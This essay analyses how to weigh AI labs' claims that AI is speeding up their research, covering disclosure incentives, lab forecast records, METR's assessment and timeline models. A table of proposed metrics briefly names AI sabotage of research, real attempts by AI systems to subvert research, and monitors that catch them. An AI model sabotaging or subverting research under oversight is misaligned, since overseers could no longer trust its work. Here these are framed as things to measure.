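In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed a sender who knows a fact and can misreport it without penalty, and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. The sender wants the receiver to act as if the fact were somewhat different, and the receiver knows this. They found that the sender can communicate only a rough range, which gets rougher as their interests diverge.

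Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab's speed-up is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 3, and that the lab wants readers to believe it is 0.2 higher than it is. If readers took exact numbers at face value, a lab with a true speed-up of 1.5 would claim 1.7. Readers would learn to subtract 0.2, the lab would add more, and readers could no longer infer the true speed-up from an exact number.

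A lab that wants to seem slightly faster than it is can still inform readers by calling its speed-up only "modest" or "large". Suppose readers take "modest" to mean a speed-up of 1 to 1.6 times and guess 1.3, and take "large" to mean 1.6 to 3 times and guess 2.3. A lab whose true speed-up is 1.5 wants them to believe 1.7. If it says "modest", their guess is 0.4 lower than the lab wants, and if it says "large", their guess is 0.6 higher, so it does best by truthfully saying "modest". A lab that wanted to seem faster by 0.5 or more would always say "large", and readers would learn nothing from its claim.

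A forecaster who can't check a lab's precise multiplier should therefore treat it much like a claim that the speed-up is "large". The model also assumes that readers know which way the lab wants to sway them, but a lab whose readers include investors and safety reviewers may want to sway them in both directions.

A lab can stay silent about facts that readers can check, but it can't safely lie about them. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed why silence can then reveal unfavorable information. If four labs with speed-ups of 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 2 all want to look fast but stay silent, readers assume the average, 1.55. The labs at 1.6 and 2 therefore gain by publishing their figures. Readers now expect the remaining two to average 1.3, so the lab at 1.4 publishes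 as well, and readers can work out that the last silent lab is the slowest.

Something like this may have happened with pretraining loss. OpenAI published its figures in November 2026, and Kaplan published Anthropic's 12 days later, writing that labs rarely share such data and that he was responding in kind. A lab that keeps its loss curve private now looks more conspicuous than it did before OpenAI's announcement.

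The inference from silence fails if publishing does a lab enough harm. Suppose speed-ups are again spread evenly from 1 to 3, and publishing harms a lab as much as looking slower by 0.5 would. Labs with speed-ups below 2 then stay silent, and readers guess 1.5 for each of them, though the true figure could be anywhere between 1 and 2. If the fastest labs also have the most valuable secrets, silence could even suggest a large speed-up. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for its redactions in the METR assessment.

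A lab's silence is also hard to interpret when readers don't know whether it has made the relevant measurement. METR's agreement with Anthropic partly solved this problem, because METR could tell readers that important evidence existed even where it couldn't describe it. When a lab wants to look fast to investors and slow to regulators, readers also can't tell whether it is withholding evidence of slow progress or of fast progress.

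### Where a lab makes its claims

The penalty for being wrong varies a lot between the places where labs describe their progress.

| Document | Main audience | What the lab gains from | Penalty for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share-offering papers | Investors and their lawyers | Promising growth while listing every risk | Lawsuits over material errors and omissions |
| System card | Researchers, customers, journalists | Showing that a model is capable and safe | Contradiction by people who test the model |
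| Risk report | Safety reviewers, policymakers | Staying below safety thresholds | Critical reviews and public corrections |
| Essay | The public, policymakers | Telling a vivid story | Mostly reputation |
| Podcast | Anyone interested | Sounding confident and well informed | Very little |

Under US law, investors can sue a company over a material error in a registration statement, such as an S-1, without proving that it meant to mislead them. That makes the figures in an S-1 unusually trustworthy. The law gives companies much less reason to limit their warnings, because investors are far more likely to sue over a risk the company left out than over one that never happened. The risks listed in Anthropic's S-1 fill 93 pages (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, 2026) and include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include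 human extinction*, 2026). Mowshowitz still thinks Anthropic played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and trying to sound like a normal company.

Anthropic announced in such a filing that it had met its threshold. Once it had reached that conclusion, hiding it from investors would have been legally dangerous. The filing is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic had concluded it met the threshold, but much weaker evidence that the conclusion was right.

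A lab is penalised for errors in its risk report only if someone qualified reads the report closely. In its first review of Anthropic's February report, METR criticised the report for counting a missing survey answer as a no. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which took into account corrections that Anthropic was expected to make, METR no longer had any issue with how the company presented its evidence. A report that no outsider has reviewed will probably still contain more errors like this.

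Claims made on podcasts aren't always the least accurate, though they are the easiest to make. Amodei estimated a 15–20% speed-up in an interview, far less than the fourfold gain in the Mythos Preview system card two months later. Promises made in interviews can also be worth following up. A commenter at Redwood Research recalled Jack Clark telling the podcaster Ezra Klein that one of his priorities for the year was better data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic published some such data in September.

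### The labs' forecasting record

Readers can also judge a lab's present claims by its past forecasts, if those forecasts included a date and were worded clearly enough to check.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed for the industry, close but late at Anthropic |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI may be writing "essentially all of the code" in 12 months | March 2026 | Missed |
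| Sam Altman, October 2025: plausibly "an intern-level AI research assistant" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own definition |
| Anthropic, April 2026: doubling progress needs about ten times the observed uplift | No date | Probably too slow |
| Altman, October 2025: plausibly "a legitimate AI researcher" | March 2028 | Open |
| Anthropic, June 2026: Claude's code to be "strictly better" than people's "within the year" | By June 2027 at the latest | Open |

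When Amodei made his forecasts about code at the Council on Foreign Relations, he did not specify whose code he meant. He was clearly wrong about programmers in general. Google's share was 50% in autumn 2025, and the average in Sonar's survey was 42% for the year. Anthropic came closer, with more than 80% by May 2026, eight months after the deadline, or at least 90% by its leaders' looser count.

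Amodei's forecast was too early, but someone who believed it and allowed an extra year would have been closer than someone who expected little to change, since AI's share of the code at Anthropic had been in the low single digits before February 2025. Neither would have learned much about the pace of research. In Redwood Research's check on the forecast, which looked at code committed to the relevant repositories, Greenblatt guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI really wrote 90% of the code.

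Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set the research intern target in a livestream. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes him as calling it "plausible", so missing the target would not have proved him wrong. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

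OpenAI's figures show that its researchers rely heavily on AI agents. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour, up from less than one in June. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. Experiments per researcher had reached a record, but researchers also had more compute by then. Most of these numbers measure how much agents did, and only indirectly what they achieved. OpenAI itself cautioned that overall progress would probably not grow as fast as these numbers.

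An update in November gave a better idea of what the intern could do. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). OpenAI's definition allows for human direction, so an agent that fails most half-day tasks alone might still qualify. But anyone who expected an intern to reliably finish several days' work would call the target only partly met. OpenAI set the target, defined it and judged whether it was met, so it had plenty of room to judge itself generously.

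Labs have also underestimated how much AI speeds up their progress. In April, Anthropic estimated in the Mythos Preview system card that doubling overall progress through AI assistance would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". In November it determined that it had met the threshold for a doubling, although the average uplift in staff polls had only tripled, from about 4 to about 12. The two statements don't strictly conflict, because Anthropic gave no date in April and based its November determination partly on future models. But a reader who relied on the April estimate would have expected a doubling to be much further off. Greenblatt objected to the estimate in Redwood Research's April post, and his own guess, that an uplift of about five would be enough, seems to have been closer.

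These cases are too few to calculate how accurate labs' forecasts are, and people remember them because they were striking. They do suggest that labs are better at predicting what their models will do than how widely people will use them or how much faster research will go. The Decoder quotes the June forecast about code quality in full, including Anthropic's judgement that Claude's code was somewhat worse than its engineers' in late 2025 and had since become roughly as good. A forecaster who wants to test Anthropic again could ask how it plans to compare Claude's code with its engineers'.

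### What insiders can and cannot see

Insiders see new models months before anyone else. They also see failed experiments, plans for larger training runs and early measurements that may never become public. In June, Anthropic argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that people need direct evidence from inside the labs. Greenblatt made a similar point about Mythos Preview. The staff survey, despite its flaws, was almost the only direct public evidence of how much the model was helping.

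METR's experience also supports the insiders' claims, since its team had not expected a substantial acceleration before seeing Anthropic's confidential evidence. An outsider who dismissed what Anthropic's staff were saying would have been slower to notice the acceleration.

People who work at a lab have usually chosen to do so because they expect AI to matter a great deal, and many own shares in the lab. They talk to one another all day and often read the same internal messages, so an opinion shared by a thousand employees is much weaker evidence than one reached independently by a thousand people. In Anthropic's follow-up interviews about Mythos Preview, research contributions turned out to be smaller than staff had first thought, which suggests that staff can overestimate a new model's results in their first weeks with it.

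Insiders' knowledge is also narrow. Engineers can see that a task took an hour instead of a day, but not whether the whole company is learning faster. They know no more about rival labs than outsiders do. Knowing a model well does little to help them predict how quickly hospitals or factories will adopt it. A forecaster should therefore trust insiders most about what their newest models can do, less about the pace of the whole lab, and least about dates for changes in the wider world.

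### Claims that outsiders can check

A claim is easier to check if the lab defines the quantity, gives a baseline and a date, and explains how it got the number. "AI makes our staff four times as productive" lacks most of these details. Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish the exact survey question, say how long people had spent answering it, and state how large the company and named leaders such as Kaplan believed the uplift was. He wrote that it would be even better for an outside group to survey staff and managers at several labs in the same way.

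Chan and colleagues go further and propose 14 metrics.

| Source of data | Proposed metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI performance on AI research tasks; how this compares with people and with people using AI; how often oversight systems catch an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in compute needed for a given performance |
| Surveys | AI use and productivity gains reported by staff; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
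| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-produced work, by level of review; real attempts by AI systems to subvert research |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how the lab divides its compute; compute as a share of research spending; which actions AI systems may take with and without human approval |

Software that recorded how researchers divide their time would supply the number most needed for Kwa's estimate, although staff might object to the monitoring. Compute as a share of research spending comes from a company's accounts, so it depends less on anyone's impressions. If that share rises, the lab may be replacing people with AI, or it may only be running bigger experiments. Headcount is harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues expect it to stay high, or even rise, as long as people remain the bottleneck.

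The yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance is the closest measure of the pace of progress, but it can't separate the gains that AI found from those that people found.

Chan and colleagues also rate how reluctant companies would be to share each kind of information. They expect little resistance to publishing benchmark results and staff surveys, which labs already publish, but much more to disclosing defects, attempts at subversion and AI's part in major decisions. If they are right, voluntary publication will favour the numbers that make a lab look good. They propose that governments collect the more sensitive figures in confidence and possibly publish only industry totals.

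In September 2026 Anthropic published three measurements of its own in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover how much of its AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. The figure for AI-led research attracted the most attention. Campbell (2026) reports it in the headline, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

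Anthropic distinguishes work that AI leads from work in which it collaborates with people. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the concern is AI making more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. The 26% figure is therefore more relevant to automation than the share of code AI writes, but it doesn't measure a speed-up. AI leading 26% of the work might make the lab only slightly faster if that work was mostly routine, but the effect could be large if it included the hardest decisions.

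The oversight measurement is less useful for forecasting dates, but it is relevant to how much of the work AI could safely take over. Compute allocation is the easiest of the three for an outsider to verify. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and hopes its verifiability would help labs pace development together. A steady shift of compute from serving customers to running research agents would be hard to explain without some increase in automation.

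Anthropic published its methods so that other labs could produce comparable figures. OpenAI had sorted its coding agents' activity into six phases of research using a framework from Epoch AI, which could also make comparisons easier. Until labs use the same definitions, each figure is most useful when compared with later figures from the same lab, and a single value from September can't show a trend.

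Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They would monitor these measurements, verify safety practices and report incidents. If they could see the underlying records, they could catch errors that METR might have missed when working from what Anthropic gave it over a few months. How much they could help forecasters would depend on what Anthropic let them publish.

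## How a speed-up changes a timeline forecast

If a forecaster believes that AI has sped up a lab's research, AI may already be more capable than the forecaster thought, which means a larger H in the time-horizon formula. AI may also be improving faster now, which means a smaller d. Or progress may be about to accelerate further as better AI speeds up research, in which case d keeps shrinking.

### How far along, and how fast

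The difference between AI being further along than expected and AI improving faster than expected matters most for distant milestones. Suppose one milestone is two years away and another is six. If AI turns out to be a year further along than expected, they move to one and five years away. If AI turns out to be improving twice as fast, they move to one and three years away.

In a Redwood Research post in April 2026, Greenblatt wrote that a true fourfold serial uplift at Anthropic would cut his median forecast for the Automated Coder from four years away to about 1.3 years. In a footnote, he attributed almost all of the change to AI being further along than he had realised, rather than to faster progress.

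His other numbers fit this explanation. By his formula, a fourfold uplift would make overall progress 1.75 times as fast as it would be without AI, compared with 1.18 times for the 1.55-fold uplift he thought more likely. If only the pace changed, the four-year wait would shrink to 4 × 1.18 / 1.75, or about 2.7 years. For the wait to shrink to 1.3 years, AI must also have only about half as far to go. This estimate is rough because his forecast probably includes some future acceleration. But his forecast for a later milestone, which he calls AI R&D parity, also fits. Its median would move from five years away to 2.5, so the gap between the two medians would hardly change, from 1 year to 1.2, whereas much faster progress should have shortened it.

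Uplift can show how capable AI is because it depends on what models achieve in real work. If staff would have to work four times as fast to produce the same output without AI, the models must be doing a large part of the job, whatever their benchmark scores.

A speed-up today is also evidence about the future pace. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic argued that if AI had accelerated the model's development, the acceleration would have come from earlier, weaker models, so it would not be evidence that Mythos Preview itself speeds up development. Greenblatt thought this was backwards, because if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, stronger ones should speed it up even more.

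### Counting a speed-up once

Only the unexpected part of a speed-up should move a forecast. Suppose a forecaster expected AI to be speeding up progress by 1.5 times this autumn and the Automated Coder to arrive in 2030. A credible report of 1.5 times should leave the date at 2030, and a report of 1.3 times should move it later, even though it also reports a speed-up.

In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, especially on programming tasks whose results are easy to verify. Time horizons might have reached eight hours by August. They had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. Progress had sped up, but without any very large jumps, which gave anyone who had taken the eight-hour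 scenario seriously a reason to give it less weight.

Forecasters can also count the same speed-up twice. Suppose a milestone is 45 points above today's best model on a capability index. The best score used to rise by 15 points a year and has recently risen by 30 a year, roughly the change that METR measured at Anthropic. The milestone is three years away on the old trend and 18 months away on the recent one. A forecaster who reads that AI has doubled the pace, and so doubles the recent trend, gets nine months. This counts AI's help twice, because the recent trend is already faster partly as a result of that help.

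The mistake is harder to see when a trend covers both periods. If progress was 15 points in the first year and 30 in the second, the average is 22.5 points a year. The forecaster should then multiply that average by 30 / 22.5, or 1.33, to get the current pace. Any further speed-up has to come from AI helping more next year than it does now.

Until August 2026, the AI Futures model contained a subtle version of this error. Its developers used recent data to estimate how much each gain in effective compute lengthens time horizons, but assumed effective compute was growing only as fast as it would have without AI's help. Suppose time horizons doubled three times in a year when AI made effective compute grow 1.2 times as fast. Without AI's help, they would have doubled only 2.5 times, but the model would use three as the rate without AI. Applying the 1.2-times speed-up to future growth would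 then give a forecast of 3.6 doublings a year instead of three. The developers fixed this once they thought AI was helping enough for the error to matter.

### Extrapolating uplift

In the same update, the AI Futures Project changed its preferred method for forecasting when the Automated Coder will arrive. The new method is based on how much AI speeds up coding (the uplift) and how large that speed-up would be once a lab no longer needed human software engineers, rather than on how long a task AI can complete. The simplest version assumes that the gain, which is uplift minus one, grows exponentially. It subtracts one because an uplift of 1 means that AI provides no help.

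If U is today's coding uplift, U* the uplift at the Automated Coder and D the number of months in which the gain doubles, then

months remaining = D × log₂[(U* − 1) / (U − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months for the gain (the uplift minus 1), and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

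The table keeps the required uplift at 20 and varies the other two numbers.

| Coding uplift now | Gain doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04× | 31 months | 44 months | 62 months |
| 1.2× | 23 months | 33 months | 46 months |
| 1.5× | 18 months | 26 months | 37 months |
| 2× | 15 months | 21 months | 30 months |
| 4× | 9 months | 13 months | 19 months |

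Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the speed-up for new participants in METR's second trial, as roughly a lower bound. The top of the range is Anthropic's fourfold survey result. He also considered Greenblatt's private estimate that AI was making research labour as a whole 1.7 times as productive. These figures measure different things, and only the trial measured how long coding tasks took, so his figure of 2 for coding is a judgement based on several kinds of evidence.

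The project began its estimate of the doubling time with Anthropic's surveys, which it read as showing a rise in the speed-up from 1.25× to 4× in seven months. The gain over 1× therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and treating it as if it had arrived on schedule lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

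The survey results also support the slower figure. Anthropic's published average for August 2025 was 1.5×, not 1.25×. With 1.5× as the starting point, the gain grew sixfold, and the same correction for Mythos Preview gives a doubling time of almost five months.

If staff exaggerate the gain by the same factor in every survey, the estimate of the gain's doubling time is still correct, and only the starting point is wrong. Starting at Greenblatt's 1.55 instead of the reported 4 adds about 2.5 doublings, which take about a year at Kokotajlo's pace. If the exaggeration grows over time, the estimated doubling time is also wrong, and that error affects every later doubling in the forecast.

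The forecast is much less sensitive to the required uplift. The full AI Futures model gives a median required uplift of 32, while Kokotajlo used 20, but using the higher figure delays the forecast by less than four months. This is the method's main advantage over forecasting from time horizons, because nobody knows how long a time horizon an Automated Coder would need. In February, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) had already suggested that even rough estimates of uplift could narrow a forecast more than time horizons do.

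Assuming steady exponential growth could still underestimate the gain, because in the full model the gain grows almost exponentially at first and then faster as AI gets close to being able to do every coding task.

### Whether three methods make three witnesses

The August model also has a revenue method. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecaster guesses what that revenue would be when the leading company first has an Automated Coder, then works out when revenue will reach that level. With a hypothetical guess of 30 times today's revenue, the company would need another 22 points, which would take about 18 months at 15 points a year.

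Revenue is easy to measure but depends on more than capability. A company can earn more by raising its margins or by using more of its chips to serve customers. The developers also expected growth to slow. Their median for the current rate was fivefold to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold. If revenue grows sixfold a year, the invented example takes 23 months.

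The older time-horizon method remains the third option. Each developer weighted the three to produce an overall forecast, with uplift getting the most weight.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. He had guessed the inputs before anyone calculated the results, and the methods use different data: staff surveys and trials, company accounts, and METR's tests. The revenue method would be unaffected if METR's tasks were badly unrepresentative.

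The three methods use the same forecast of how quickly effective compute will grow, so if a chip shortage slowed that growth, all three dates would move later. One person also guessed what uplift, revenue and time horizon an Automated Coder would require, and someone who feels that it is about two years away may choose numbers that produce that date. The developers admitted that they might have done this unconsciously. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before he chose his uplift parameters.

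The agreement made Kokotajlo slightly more confident, which seems about right. Brendan Halstead, another of the model's developers, trusted it less. With his inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, but he lowered this to 60% to allow for factors it left out.

### How the forecasts moved

The developers moved their dates later before moving them earlier. The model they used for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, had forecast full coding automation in 2027 or 2028. In December 2025 their new model forecast 2032, and the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* post attributes more of the change to better modelling than to new evidence. The result conflicted with Kokotajlo's intuition that coding automation could not be more than five years away, but he mostly went with the model. His own median for the Automated Coder was late 2029.

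By April 2026 that median was mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved from 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project gave several reasons. METR had revised its task suite and tested new models, and Kokotajlo now thought time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every 5.5. He had also lowered the 80%-reliability time horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

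Simple exponential arithmetic roughly reproduces Kokotajlo's revision, although the full model has many other parts. With late 2029 about 46 months away, the faster doubling time brings the date forward by about a year. Cutting the required horizon to a third removes another 1.6 doublings, or about six months, for a total of about a year and a half. So about a third of the revision came from his impression that AI was closer to the milestone, and the rest from the measured trend.

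The forecasters gave a little weight to claims from the labs, where some researchers they respect had kept predicting automated research sooner than the forecasters did. The forecasters reasoned that if nobody at the labs had expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then.

In August the dates moved only slightly earlier, despite the new methods. The developers also clarified that their forecasts assumed AI would progress as fast as was technically feasible. Only some of their earlier forecasts had allowed for deliberate slowdowns, so small changes between the older and newer dates may mean little.

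### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* describes AI automating coding and then becoming superintelligent during 2027, with many numerical predictions along the way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the events forecast for 2027 would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029.

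The grade depends on how the results are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories in several ways, which gave 58% to 66%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered these a worse guide. By August, with more data, they put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. They calculated that a steady 75% pace would bring the Automated Coder in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo thought 60% would mean early 2028.

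Predictions that share an overall grade can differ widely in accuracy. In the February grading, the speed-up from AI was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point, partly because the project had since reduced its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction were much closer to the predicted pace. Nine months later, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's findings that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. AI's contribution may really have grown that quickly, but such a large swing also shows how uncertain the estimates are.

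### Revisions after the METR assessment

Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's estimates as a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive. They now predicted a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo had given only even odds of one before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

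They used several methods.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in uplift gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential trend in uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

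The straight-line trend in research taste gives 2027 even if progress stays at its recent pace, which shows how much of the revision comes from that pace alone. The later dates, for automation and reported uplift, also leave out any further acceleration, but they rely on Anthropic's own measurements and on staff estimates that may be too high.

The earliest date comes from the model runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November. In a typical one of these runs, AI had matched a median researcher's taste by September, so choosing them also assumes that AI is further along. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that also had a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates became later, because the speed-up in those runs was growing more slowly than in most of the others.

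Keeping only the model runs that match METR's estimate treats that estimate as certain. If METR's evidence were ten times as likely under a true speed-up of at least 1.7 as under a smaller one, a forecaster who started with a 4% chance of such a speed-up should end with about 29%. That 4% may have been too low, since Lifland and colleagues now think their model was wrong. They looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion, which is another reason to doubt dates taken from a small and unusual set of the model's runs.

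Other forecasters changed their timelines by very different amounts. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected it by 2030, and possibly in 2027. As reasons for the change, he cited METR's findings, AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to verify, and several months of debate.

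Mowshowitz had made most of his revision before METR published. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He thought anyone making a large revision now was mostly correcting for not having believed the labs earlier.

The AI researcher Ege Erdil's forecast remained much further from the AI Futures Project's. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reported that Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. His 20% chance is compatible with that median because a forecast can put substantial probability on early dates and still have a long tail.

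Forecasts on prediction platforms were closer to the early dates even before METR's assessment. As of December 2025, an aggregate of forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. That date is only loosely comparable with the others because artificial general intelligence is defined differently from the other milestones.

Recent results give some support to people who have moved their forecasts earlier. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when a leader predicted something within six months, expecting it in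 six to 18 months would have worked well. That rule is based on a single period of fast progress and could fail if progress slowed.

There is also evidence that forecasters overestimate how capable AI already is. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

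That does not automatically add 20 months to a forecast, because someone who requires a one-year horizon on METR's tasks before declaring an Automated Coder has probably already allowed for real work being harder than the tests. Naam's finding on growth is more damaging. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than either the benchmark-based estimates or *AI 2027* would predict, and the strictness of the forecaster's requirement cannot explain that.

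### Superintelligence within a year

The day after METR published its assessment, Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounded. She called the assessment the most important news about AI risk in the past couple of years.

Speed-ups compound only if each gain in capability speeds up research enough to bring the next gain sooner. In the simplest version, each equal step in capability multiplies the pace of progress by the same factor. If the pace took 12 months to double, the next doubling takes six months because AI is now advancing twice as fast. The following doublings take three months, then six weeks, and so on, so all the doublings after the first fit into 12 months, at the end of which the formula gives an infinite pace.

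No real process reaches an infinite pace, but the calculation shows why the naive forecast is so short. The forecast also depends surprisingly little on how much progress superintelligence requires. Whether it requires five or ten years of progress at the old pace, it would arrive in the last few weeks of those 12 months.

The result depends heavily on how much AI has sped up progress so far. The calculation above attributes the whole doubling to AI, whereas METR attributed about 80% of the increase to it. Let a be the factor by which AI multiplies the pace, and suppose that it grew from 1 in October 2025 to its current value a year later. With simple compounding, 1/a falls in a straight line, so

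years until the formula reaches infinity = 1 / (a − 1).

METR thought an overall pace of 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not be surprising. In the table, AI's share of the increase stays at 80%.

| Overall pace in October 2026 | Speed-up from AI (a) | Time until the formula reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.23× | 4.4 years |
| 2× | 1.67× | 1.5 years |
| 3× | 2.14× | 10.5 months |

Even if compounding is certain, METR's uncertainty about the past year is enough to shift the forecast between 2027 and 2031. If AI was already helping noticeably in October 2025, its contribution has grown less since then, which makes both dates later.

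Simple compounding also assumes that doubling the pace never gets harder. If each doubling required 1.5 times as much progress as the one before, the remaining doublings in the 12-month example would take three years instead of one. If each required twice as much progress as the one before, the pace would double once a year, without any explosion.

Doubling might get harder because, as Cotra points out, a lab that finds improvements faster also uses up the easy ones faster. This is partly why she estimated the uplift behind today's doubled pace to be as high as ten, though she called that figure very uncertain.

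Doubling the pace again requires a much larger uplift. If labour and experiments matter equally, and better methods account for two-thirds of progress, reaching four times the old pace means improving methods 5.5 times as fast as before AI. That requires an uplift of about 30, up from about 6 for the first doubling, and more as good ideas get scarcer. At Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time, uplift would take about a year to grow that much, so the pace would double no faster than it did the first time. The acceleration can compound only if uplift grows faster as AI improves faster.

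That is plausible, since uplift probably depends more on how capable the models are than on elapsed time. But some steps, such as training new models, do not speed up when researchers do. Labs have to train new models before they can use their new methods, and when the AI Futures Project added this delay to its forecasting model in August, very fast accelerations became less likely. Halstead also gave a 25% chance that unknown bottlenecks would make the period from an Automated Coder to top-expert AI last at least six months.

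People may remain one of the slow steps. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify, even after AI can do every task they can define. He points to software engineering, where many teams use AI to write nearly 100% of their code but have sped up only moderately. But METR, whose researchers had seen far more of Anthropic's work than Narayanan had, found no obvious bottleneck at the company for the next year.

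Cotra's extrapolation can be tested before the year is out. If the pace doubled in the year to October 2026 and the acceleration compounds in the simple way, Anthropic should be progressing at about four times its old pace by April 2027. If the pace is still close to double by then, a forecaster should drop the one-year date, though AI would still be improving much faster than in 2025.

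## From faster AI research to transformative AI

Even if AI progress at Anthropic keeps speeding up, the economy could take many more years to change. A lab could hand all its engineering and research to AI while hospitals, builders and courts carried on much as before. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They were forecasting what AI could do, and employers might take far longer to use it.

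Faster AI progress shortens only part of the wait for transformative AI. In a made-up example, a forecaster expects labs to need six years to automate AI research and four more to develop other technology, such as capable robots. The forecaster expects firms and governments to need another six years after that to reorganise around it. If AI progress becomes twice as fast, the first ten years shrink to five and the total falls from 16 years to 11, a cut of less than a third. The total would fall further if AI also sped up the reorganisation.

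People who expect a rapid transformation argue that automated AI research would produce AI that is good at almost everything, and that this ability would spread to other sciences and to ordinary work. They think digital labour would then be so cheap that people could use it to clear most of the remaining obstacles.

### From AI research to general ability

A lab that had automated its research could direct that research toward any skill it wanted its models to have. Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, work that Claude already does well. It adds that research taste may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining why a joke is funny.

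The main objection is that AI may be improving fastest at work that software can check. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Automated researchers with this weakness might build models that share it and so do poorly at the many jobs in which nobody can define success in advance.

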